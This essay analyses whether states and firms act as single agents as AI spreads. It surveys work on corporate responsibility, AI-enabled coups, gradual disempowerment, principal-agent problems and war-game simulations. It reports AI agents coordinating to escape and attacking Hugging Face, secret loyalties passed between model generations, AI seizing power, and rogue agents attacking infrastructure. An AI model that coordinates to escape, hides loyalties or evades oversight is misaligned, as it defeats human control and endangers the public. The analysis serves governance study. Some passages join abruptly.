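In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). It would be hard to name one person who caused the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has opposed OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, points out that employees made decisions at every step: how to test a model of unknown ability, how closely to supervise it, what to do when they found agents coordinating to escape, and how soon to restart after a partial repair. When the agents crashed a service they were using as a message board, OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board as a side effect. Each of these decisions might have looked reasonable to the person who made it.

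The philosopher Philip Pettit discusses a similar case in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer in charge assumed they were closed, and the captain had no light on the bridge to warn him. Managers had turned down requests for one, and one manager had urged crews to leave Zeebrugge 15 minutes early. The official inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company. But a prosecution for manslaughter collapsed because English law then required a senior individual to be personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007, so a court can now convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work.

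Pettit argues that a company can fairly be held responsible if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge which is better, and can act on that judgement. Many companies meet these conditions through their boards and procedures. If the law pursued only individuals, often nobody would fully answer for the harm, and people could arrange their businesses to produce that result. Pettit still holds individuals responsible for their own part in what the company does.

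A divided company may fail the last of Pettit's conditions, because no one in it can make the others act on a warning. Pettit replies that holding a group responsible can help make it responsible, much as parents treat children as responsible before they fully are. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to give someone the power to prevent them.

In the bonus example, suppose each day of work on features is worth $3,000 to the company. The bonus produces 20 more of these days, worth $60,000, and costs $28,000, for a net gain of $32,000. But it also lets two more flaws reach the public. If the company expects to pay more than $16,000 for each flaw, the bonus loses money and the managers should drop it. The court doesn't need to know who designed the bonus or whether anybody meant to reduce testing.

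A promise that a state can enforce should predict a company's behavior better than a blog post or a remark at a conference. According to Not For Private Gain, state attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI about the kinds of decisions that led to the attack. If a state can enforce those commitments, OpenAI pays for breaking them no matter which faction was to blame, so the people who made them have more reason to make sure others keep them. This incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

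## Will AI make states and firms more like single agents?

OpenAI's board reversed its 2023 firing of Sam Altman largely because the company could not run without the staff who backed him. Most leaders have a milder version of this problem, since the people who carry out their decisions have their own aims. If AI systems did the work and pursued only the leader's aims, a company or government might come much closer to having a single will. Whether that would be good for everyone else depends on who the leader is and how anyone could remove them.

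### A company made of copies

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI would let companies grow much larger by making coordination easier. In many industries, big companies have an advantage because they can spread fixed costs over more sales. But coordinating people gets harder faster than a company grows, and this eventually limits its size. Copies of an AGI that all try to do what one person wants would avoid much of this difficulty, so a company could profitably run a far larger part of the economy.

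A sales manager who wants a bigger budget may exaggerate next year's demand. Head office knows that managers do this, so it discounts the forecast or pays somebody to check it. A copy that shares head office's aims has no reason to exaggerate, so head office can ask it for a forecast and save the expense of checking.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea much further by imagining an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of the AI version could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would then absorb what the copies had learned. Such a company would meet all four assumptions behind treating a group as one agent. Patel is only 25 per cent sure that fully automated firms will work roughly this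 way.

### What the argument needs

The argument assumes that large organisations are clumsy mainly because their members have different aims. Many people who have worked in one would say that they wanted the company to succeed but that nobody could understand the whole plan. Loyal copies don't solve this problem, because each may still see only part of the situation, like Bendor and Hammond's officials. Patel proposes merging what the copies know, which may work but would take a lot of computing power.

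A bigger assumption is that developers can reliably align an AI system to a particular person. The copies would have to keep that person's aims after months of different work, and correctly guess what the person would want in new situations. Modest improvements in following instructions would matter a great deal. If managers at each of five levels carry out 90 per cent of what they hear from above, only 59 per cent of the original instruction survives. If they each carry out 99 per cent, 95 per cent survives. But copies would tend to make the same mistake everywhere, with nobody left to notice it. Human managers misunderstand their boss in different ways, so their colleagues often notice.

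There also has to be a person whose aims the copies can share, such as a founder whom nobody can outvote. A board might not work, because loyal AI workers remove disagreement among those who carry out decisions but not among those who make them. Even with a perfectly loyal workforce, Ana, Ben and Cleo's board would still have accepted both conditions for releasing a model while rejecting the release. The AI workers would have to send the question back or settle it themselves.

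Finally, the company's owners have to be able to follow what it is doing. Patel concedes in a footnote that the principal-agent problem between AI managers and shareholders would get worse, because the managers would know everything and the shareholders "roughly nothing". A company with a single mind can also be wrong, and Patel expects firms will still need profits and losses in the market to keep their internal plans realistic.

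### Can the centre know enough?

Even an organisation whose members are all loyal may do better if the centre leaves decisions to people on the spot. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners can never gather all the local knowledge they need, such as which lorry is half empty today. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) works out how AI might change this.

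In one model, a headquarters deals with two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. A manager who owns her café will try harder, because she can still profit from what she learns if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that return she could get on her own. Central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60 per cent to meet this condition.

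If a manager can't pass on what she knows, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, and she should own it herself. This is Hayek's argument. AI weakens it by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy. AI also lets headquarters handle more cafés at once. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only five, central ownership is guaranteed to be better in the model only when λ is above about 2.5. That threshold falls to about 1.25 if headquarters can process information from all ten.

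Something like this happened well before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. The cookie shops are better evidence of greater unity, because a growing market share shows only that a company is bigger, and managers in a big company can disagree as much as those in a small one.

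Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, a drone in combat can't always wait for an answer, and the law may still require a human doctor or pilot. They expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves.

### A coup with few accomplices

Even a dictator needs enough soldiers willing to fight and officials willing to administer. This principal-agent problem benefits most citizens because it limits what a ruler can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for these people by doing their jobs. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might then seize power with very few human supporters. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

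Leaders might make such systems openly loyal to themselves. Suppose a government buys robot soldiers during a military crisis, trained to obey both the law and the president, and nobody settles which comes first. The robots will then obey some of the president's illegal orders. Leaders could also make the loyalty secret. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until the army was using systems that had it. Or a few people might have sole use of the best AI, because the developer withholds it from the public for safety and from most employees for security. They could use it to plan a coup or to hack into the army's existing machines.

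Human officers protect against a plot because any one of them may refuse and raise the alarm. For a rough estimate, suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one will is 92 per cent. If copies of one AI system hold those posts and all respond alike, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so 92 per cent is too high, but the gap would still be large.

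Refusal doesn't always stop an order. One of the report's examples is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line dismissed him. But the refusals caused an outcry, and Nixon had to accept another prosecutor. If a single obedient AI system had held all three posts, the public might have heard much less about the dismissal.

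The uniformity of AI systems could also make a country safer, because if their developer has trained them well to refuse illegal orders, they will all refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to write explicit rules against helping with coups, outsiders to test for hidden loyalties, and armies to buy AI from several suppliers. They don't think AI systems will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they expect strong pressure to make the systems follow the law. But they worry that a leader could override this pressure, especially in a war.

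Better alignment would not remove the danger of a coup, since developers could align AI systems to a plotter. If they tried to do this but failed without noticing, the coup might still succeed at first, until the AI systems took power for themselves.

This argument is about what could become possible, not how likely a coup is. Mature democracies have rarely had even an attempted military coup, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try one. But attempts have been rare partly because soldiers have refused to take part, so that record is a poor guide to armies without human soldiers.

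An analyst who treats the US and China as single actors would miss this danger. If the American army replaced its troops with machines loyal to the president, the analyst would conclude that the US had become stronger. If the president then used the machines to cancel an election, the US would fit the single-actor model better than before, because it would have one set of aims, one decision-maker and obedient forces. Legislators, officials and citizens would be worse off, even though the analyst had counted them as part of the country that became stronger.

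Advice that treats a country as a single agent can overlook the risk of a group within it seizing power. For example, someone who wants "the US" to beat China may favour putting all the country's advanced AI work into one government project. Davidson and colleagues think a single project would make a coup significantly easier, because the whole government would depend on its AI systems and nobody outside the project would have the expertise to check them for hidden loyalties. There may be good reasons to accept that risk, such as keeping the technology from terrorists, but a writer who overlooks the risk can't weigh it against them.

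### When nobody decides

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. A government that lives on taxes needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn money. It also can't treat them too badly if its soldiers and police come from their families. The paper argues that this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because we have never been without it.

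Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. In the US, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, the government could similarly fund itself by taxing AI profits, and would have much less to lose by ignoring the public.

Each step in handing a state's or firm's work to AI could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a ministry can save money by automating its offices. A government may hand over more of its defence to AI for fear that its rivals will. The problem could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so aligning each one wouldn't solve it.

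Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would protect people from poverty but make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Regulation has weaknesses too, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

A state like this might have a single will that isn't any person's. Kulveit and colleagues imagine states that pursue their own survival and power regardless of what people want, and List and Pettit's account of group agents allows for that. But the state might equally have no more of a will than the wheat market, with a mass of automated offices that each respond to local pressures and no faction in charge.

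In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. They include feedback that worsens the harm but none that counteracts it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People also respond to what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank, so Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major upheavals before the AI arrives.

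This seems right about people's reactions, though it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies enriched by AI would spend some of the money on changing laws and opinions. Much of the disagreement is about timing. A strike works while employers need the strikers, so a movement that could succeed this year might fail once AI can do its members' jobs.

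### Will the agents obey?

Both the coup and the perfectly united company need AI systems that do what their leader wants. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that AI agents raise the same problems as human agents. For example, a user might give an agent $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a shopping website within a few months, without saying which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission or whether it may hire other agents. The agent would also know far more than the user about what it is doing.

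Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of rewards, monitoring and punishment will work well on AI agents that act very fast, in huge numbers, and in ways nobody can interpret. It would also be hard to give an AI agent anything like an employee's fear of losing a job. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that direct other AI systems, where each delegation can make the result differ from what the principal intended. On this view, a firm that replaced 30,000 managers with copies would still have an agency problem, now in its delegation to the copies.

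The clearest warning so far is the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated in ways their developers had not intended. Dai's argument depends on agents being good both at acting together and at doing what their leader wants, and these agents were good only at the first. If copies share an aim that their leader doesn't, they will act as an unusually disciplined faction within the organization.

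The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that fears of a catastrophic loss of control are exaggerated because they don't fit what economists have learned from a large literature on agency failures. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) explain that economists call the principal's losses "agency rents", and that economic models of agency can be used to judge such fears if they capture the relevant features of AI.

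Whether they do probably depends on who is delegating. Most of these models assume that the principal can enforce a contract or at least walk away. An estate agent who cheats can lose the commission and perhaps be sued. A company that hires AI agents has similar options as long as courts and competitors exist, so Hanson's point is fairly reassuring there. It is less reassuring for a government that has handed its police, army and tax collection to AI, because it would have to rely on those same systems to enforce anything against them.

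### How could we tell what is happening?

An organisation that automates most of its work might come under one leader's control, drift out of anyone's control, or fill up with agents that pursue their own aims. These three outcomes could look alike from outside for some time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring workers' share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends unsupervised, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would show people losing influence, but they might look the same if a president were quietly building a loyal army. Seeing what happens when someone tries to change the organisation's course would be more informative.

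| What to watch | One leader in control | Drift | Disobedient agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader gives an order that the AI systems advised against | They carry it out everywhere | Leaders seldom give one, because it costs too much to ignore the advice | Some don't carry it out, or falsely report that they have |
| Somebody else with legal authority, such as a court, tries to stop a system | The leader can keep it running | The court could stop it, but too much depends on it | The system may keep running whatever anyone orders |
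| A decision surprises outsiders | It benefits the leader or the leader's allies | It follows from competition or cost, and nobody in particular wanted it | It serves an aim that no person gave the system |

A board could deliberately run the first test by occasionally ordering something harmless that its AI managers had advised against, then asking outsiders to check whether the order was carried out. If the company obeyed the board but ignored a court, it would be united in a way that should worry everyone else.

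Secret loyalties are much harder to detect by testing. A system that secretly served the chief executive would pass the board's tests, because obeying harmless orders wouldn't conflict with that loyalty. It would reveal itself only when the board and the chief executive were in conflict. Outsiders would have to examine the training data and code beforehand, probably with the help of AI about as capable as the developer's own. That help will be harder to find the further one company pulls ahead of the rest.

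## When is it reasonable to model a group as one actor?

Most groups that matter for AI are divided, but outsiders seldom know much about the divisions and may forecast better by ignoring them. An as-if model uses a false assumption, such as a single national will, because the assumption predicts well enough. The best-known defences of such models come from economics and international relations.

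### Leaves, feathers and general staffs

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. We can predict where a tree's leaves will be thickest by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, although leaves don't seek anything. Friedman thought we could likewise predict what firms do by supposing that they calculate how to maximise profit. Few managers solve the equations, but a firm that strays too far from the profit-maximising choices will probably go out of business.

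Milton Friedman thought a theory should come with an account of when to use it, because a false assumption can be accurate enough in some cases and not in others. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. Someone who models China as one actor should likewise be able to say which Chinese decisions the model is likely to predict well. The evidence against such a model would be a rival that predicted better, by enough to justify the extra work.

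Friedman's argument also covers only prediction. A forecaster can predict well by treating the US government as one actor, but a campaigner who wants to change what the government does has to find a person to talk to.

Kenneth Waltz explained in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) why very different states might behave alike. No government stands above them, so each must look after itself. Those that do this badly suffer, and the others copy whatever succeeds. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers and Japan soon imitated the Prussian general staff. If competition is that strong, we can predict much from a state's position without knowing who runs its ministries.

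Waltz claimed less for this argument than some people who use it. He wanted to explain why balances of power keep forming, and said his theory could not predict the specific policies of individual states. He also accepted that states disappear far less often than firms, which weakens the comparison with a market, since a badly run ministry can survive for decades.

The record on AI supports Waltz only modestly. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019), by Andrew Imbrie of Georgetown University, reports that some 20 countries had published AI strategies by 2019, but documents are easy to copy. The article also notes that China's military had not completed a full revision of its doctrine since 1999, which the scholar Taylor Fravel links to rivalry between the services and other internal obstacles. Two states in similar positions that behaved differently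 for years, without either suffering for it, would count against Waltz. China's apparent lack of interest in a national AGI project might be such a case. But Waltz's defenders could reply that nobody has yet won anything by building AGI, so there is no success to copy. They would need to say in advance how long copying should take, because otherwise no delay could count against them.

### A faction for every outcome

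Models of factions can be even harder to prove wrong, because some official nearly always wanted what happened. The White House exempted Chinese open-weight models in 2026, so we can say that David Sacks won, but if it had banned them, we could have said that Sean Cairncross won. To make a forecast, an analyst must also say beforehand which official will prevail.

A model of a government's factions can be more accurate about how the government works than a single-actor model and still predict its decisions less well, because it is difficult to identify the pivotal decision-maker. Suppose a single-actor model correctly predicts 70 per cent of a government's yes-or-no decisions. An analyst who studies the factions is right 80 per cent of the time when she identifies the pivotal decision-maker, and 50 per cent of the time when she picks the wrong person. If she finds the right person 60 per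 cent of the time, she predicts 68 per cent of decisions correctly overall (0.6 × 80 plus 0.4 × 50), slightly fewer than the single-actor model. She must find the right person two-thirds of the time to match it.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest when to keep the simpler model. American officials brief reporters against one another, which gives outsiders some chance of working out who has influence. Chinese officials rarely do this, so it may be sensible to model China as a single actor more often than the US, because we know less about its divisions and not because it has fewer.

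### Do groups play games more rationally than people do?

Experiments give the as-if model some support. Game theorists usually assume that players calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. In *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) concluded from about 25 years of studies that groups in the laboratory come closer to these assumptions than individuals, who often don't fit them.

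In experiments with two games, groups have played more like selfish, logical actors than individuals have. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing. Individuals offer about 40 per cent on average and often refuse offers below 30 per cent. Groups of three offered less than individuals. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Two selfish and perfectly logical players would stop at the first turn, since each can see that the other would stop at the next. Individuals did this in only 37 of 662 games in one experiment. In another, groups stopped significantly earlier than individuals.

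Groups don't always come closer than individuals to the selfish prediction. Several studies found that groups were more likely to overbid in auctions, while others found the opposite. Groups also put more money into failing projects. When groups played employees who chose how hard to work for a fixed wage, those that talked face to face chose to work harder than individuals did, although they gained nothing by it.

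Kugler and colleagues mostly report the direction of each study's result and do not combine the results into an average effect. The effect sizes they do give use different measures. Group discussion reduced one standard measure of overconfidence by 24 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment, a single member who wanted to compete persuaded the whole group to do so in more than half of cases.

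The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both compete. It has produced most of the evidence that groups are less cooperative than individuals. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons from games that mix common and conflicting interests, and found that groups generally competed more with other groups than individuals did with other individuals. The gap was larger in four circumstances:

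- The opponent was free to choose, or always cooperated, instead of answering each move in kind.
- The members made one decision together, not separate ones.
- The two sides could talk freely.
- Their interests conflicted severely.

Talking widens the gap between individuals and groups. Kugler and colleagues explain that conversation greatly reduces competition between individuals but reduces it less between groups, which are more likely to distrust what the other side says. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* cites studies that found the effect in Japan, outside the laboratory and in a negotiation over several issues, so it isn't confined to American students playing one game.

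The evidence that groups are more rational overlaps with the evidence that they are more competitive, because competing is the self-interested choice in a prisoner's dilemma. But groups don't necessarily get more of what they want. Two groups that stop the centipede game early earn less than two individuals who trust each other. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) reports that Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter also concluded that groups are more self-interested, but noted that this doesn't always benefit their members.

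All this is weak evidence about ministries, because Kugler and colleagues mainly review what they call unitary groups, which make a joint decision and have no internal conflict over payoffs. The experiments therefore leave out the conflict that critics of single-actor models worry about. Three students in an experiment share a prize, have read the same instructions and can see that the experimenter will carry out their decision, whereas officials in a commerce department and a treasury have separate budgets and files, and may find that nobody acts on what they agreed. Larger experiments have the same limits. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, McGlynn and Harding (2009) used 487 student volunteers to study whether a group's size matters.

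In laboratory experiments, groups spend their time on facts that most members already know and neglect facts that only one or two hold. This probably applies to ministries too, because pooling information is harder there. Adding people to a meeting may therefore add little to the information the group uses.

The experiments are most useful as a warning against treating two governments as two sensible people. Individuals are often more generous and trusting than game theorists assume, but groups seem to be less generous and trusting than individuals. A forecast of how governments will negotiate over AI should probably start from the more suspicious behavior of groups.

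### Does bureaucratic politics fade in a crisis?

Imbrie, who had worked on policy planning at the State Department, proposed four conditions that affect how much bureaucratic politics matters. He expected bureaucracies to greatly influence how great powers adopted AI, because no immediate crisis was driving decisions and most leaders understood little about the technology. The American disputes of 2025 and 2026 are a rough check on his argument.

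| Condition | When bureaucratic politics should matter more | American record on AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | In calm periods | Mostly fits: Commerce moved in a day under pressure in June 2026, and reportedly stalled in the autumn |
| Stage | When officials draft options or carry out decisions | Fits: the reported delay came after Trump had approved the chip curbs |
| People | When career officials decide, not political appointees | Fits badly: Trump's own appointees led the main fights |
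| Subject | When agencies compete for scarce resources, not when leaders decide on the use of force | Partly fits: none of the fights was about using force, but they were over authority more than money |

The condition about people is the least reliable. Imbrie reasoned that career officials take a longer view than appointees, who focus on the current administration's policies. But Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross served the same president and still fought over who should control AI policy. Appointees may share a president's general aims but quarrel over details the president has not settled.

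Imbrie's condition about subject is more helpful if we also ask whose status a decision threatens. He cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's distinction between technologies that sustain existing ways of working and those that disrupt them. Software that sorts surveillance footage threatens few careers, while an autonomous system for managing battles threatens many. Imbrie's main example is the US Navy's decision not to turn its experimental X-47B drone into a full programme. A forecaster who expects "the US military" to adopt whatever AI works best will probably be right about footage-sorting software sooner than about autonomous battle management.

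A plausible mechanism for his claim about crises is that the public rallies to the president and agencies defer when time is short. The contrast at the Commerce Department in 2026 supports the claim, since the secretary and the president were the same both times. But Trump also cared more about one case than the other, and he can care a great deal about something that is not a crisis.

Broader evidence, from a study by Snyder and Diesing that Putnam cites, is hard to reconcile with the idea that divisions stop mattering under pressure. The study covered only international crises, yet looking inside governments still improved its predictions. Imbrie could answer that these divisions need not be bureaucratic politics, because leaders can disagree without speaking for their departments. That distinction matters little to a forecaster, because modelling the state as a single actor fails either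 way.

Crises also draw presidents' attention away from other security issues, so a leader may gain tighter control over the response to a crisis while officials gain freedom elsewhere. If China blockaded Taiwan, the president would probably follow the navy's movements closely, while an official deciding on export licences for AI chips might hear nothing from the White House for weeks. Even in the crisis itself, a leader has more control over what is decided than over how it is carried out. In 1962, for example, Khrushchev's generals in Cuba shot down a U-2 without asking Moscow.

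The idea that bureaucracy fades in a crisis is reasonably reliable for predicting who will make the central decision, but not for predicting what that person will know or what ships' crews, laboratories and licensing offices will do in the meantime.

### Could five people just agree to stop?

Analysts who stop treating nations as having a single will can make the opposite mistake, and treat an organisation as whatever its leader wants. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why slowing AI should be so hard when Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that it poses a huge risk. If the four jointly decided they wanted to pause, she asks, does anyone think it wouldn't happen? She adds that the leader of China would also have to agree, and asks whether the obstacle there is that none of them has his phone number, that he would refuse to talk, or that there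 is nothing he wants.

The post is short and partly a provocation, but Grace is right to ask for specifics. The phrase "arms race" can make an outcome sound beyond anyone's control. If we name the five people instead, we can ask what each of them has tried. She is also right that they are unusually capable. One is a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy, and all have arranged things that looked harder than setting up a meeting. People who say coordination is impossible should be able to say which step would fail.

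However, her question assumes that each leader commands an organisation that will obey. Altman kept his job in 2023 because the staff wanted him back, and they might not have done the same for a chief executive who had stopped their work. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, so he has superiors to persuade. China's president can settle most disputes he attends to, but he has complained in public about provinces that all build the same AI projects. Grace does ask whether the four couldn't win over "other necessary people", but she treats this as a detail when it may be most of the difficulty.

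Small doubts about whether leaders control their organisations add up. Suppose all five leaders sincerely agree to pause, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding their own organisation to it. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five succeed is only 33 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 77 per cent. The chances aren't independent, because a pause is easier to keep when rivals are keeping it too, and this strengthens Grace's case. But the calculation leaves out every developer the five don't control, including Meta.

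Events since April have not settled the matter. By September, Amodei and Altman had both said publicly that frontier development should be paced. A promise to admit outside evaluators followed, but anything that would bind the whole industry had to wait for governments. This doesn't refute Grace, because neither man had said he wanted all five to pause, which was her condition. Perhaps the simplest answer to her question is that the leaders don't want to stop as much as their warnings suggest. An analyst who blamed only "race dynamics" would overlook that possibility.

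In laboratory experiments, five people who talk freely are much more likely to cooperate than five groups are. If the leaders reach an agreement and then put it to their boards, investors and senior researchers, the negotiation will become more like one between groups, and a single determined opponent in each group may be enough to wreck it.

### Mapping who can decide, block and carry out

To avoid both mistakes, an analyst usually only needs to list who can make a particular decision, who can stop or delay it, and who has to carry it out. The table lists them for Grace's pause in three of the places concerned.

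| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide | Altman, with the board's support | Hassabis, if Alphabet's management agrees | Xi |
| Who can block or delay | The board, or staff who threaten to leave together | Alphabet's management | Ministries and provinces that want the growth |
| Who must carry it out | Managers who schedule training runs | The same, and those who allocate Google's computing power | Chinese developers, and the regulators who would check on them |

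A map like this takes an hour to make and shows where to direct further questions, but it goes out of date. Susie Wiles would have been on any map of American AI policy in the summer of 2026, but she is no longer chief of staff. Listing offices first and then noting who holds them is safer.

The map also improves advice. "The US should be able to identify who is behind an AI cyberattack" is sensible but doesn't say who should act. "The commerce secretary should pay CAISI to analyse captured AI agents, and the NSA should share what it knows about the attack" gives two offices specific tasks, and a reader can check a year later whether they did them. Specific advice is easier to get wrong, since the author may choose an office that lacks the legal power or one that its rivals will obstruct. But a knowledgeable reader can easily correct that kind of mistake, which isn't possible when the advice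 doesn't say who should follow it.

### What happens when people play the parts?

Strategy simulations divide the roles among several people, who may think of moves that an analyst working alone would miss. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games, played between 2020 and 2024, of *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build extremely powerful AI. Four teams, usually of two or three players each, represent the US, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, in secret if it likes. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

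The companies usually sided with their own governments, but Chinese and American companies did so differently. The Chinese government and company teams often spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although nobody had told them to. American companies more often bargained with their government for favours and acted without its knowledge. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected. Company teams lectured governments about safety but often cut corners near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most powerful AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it.

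The contrast in unity between China and the United States came partly from the games' designers and players. None of the games took place in China, and the players came mostly from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that a confident portrayal may not be accurate. If Jervis is right that people see rivals as more centralised than they are, Western players would have portrayed China as united whether or not it is. The facilitators also made it harder for the American team to nationalise a company, by adding checks that represented opposition in Congress or the courts.

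*Intelligence Rising* also separates governments from companies but treats each government as a single actor. The designers kept the number of teams small because, in early versions, actors who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it hardly changed the outcome. This suggests that simple models can leave out many actors, but the finding doesn't cover a commerce secretary or an army, who have powers of their own. The American team's only regular internal disruption was an election every two turns, decided by dice. A change of party often led the new president to abandon earlier agreements.

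RAND, an American research organisation, has taken the opposite approach in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which split one government into separate players and script the actions of the others. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 participants play members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. They represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. When Girven, one of the researchers, reviewed the project, his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios.

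*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control did it and are spreading. Participants' advice depended mainly on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

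*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a different scenario, in which participants split according to what they feared most. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

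Both results are relevant to the crisis question, because officials who all want to protect the country can give incompatible advice when they disagree about the facts, even without a fight over budgets. A map of offices would not show this unless it also recorded what the people in them believed. But the exercises don't show how often real officials would split in these ways. Participants had no careers at stake, and many in the cyberattack runs were analysts, not officials. The moonshot scenario also presents China as a party that has simply "decided", so the players had no reason to wonder whether its ministries agreed.

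A better test of single-actor models would run the same scenario in two versions. Half the groups would try to agree on what is best for the country. In the other half, each player would also get private instructions, such as to protect a department's budget or keep a company's goodwill. If both halves usually gave the president the same advice, internal divisions would matter less than critics suppose, at least for decisions of that kind.

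### How much detail is enough?

Someone who has to make a forecast this week can use a short test.

1. Write down the question so that a stranger could later check the answer. If you are giving advice and not making a forecast, name the office that would act.
2. Say what a single actor with the group's most obvious aims would do.
3. List who can decide, block or carry out the decision, and ask whether any of them is likely to change that answer. If not, stop.
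4. For anyone who might change it, ask whether you know enough to predict what they will do. If you don't, keep the simple forecast but be less sure of it.

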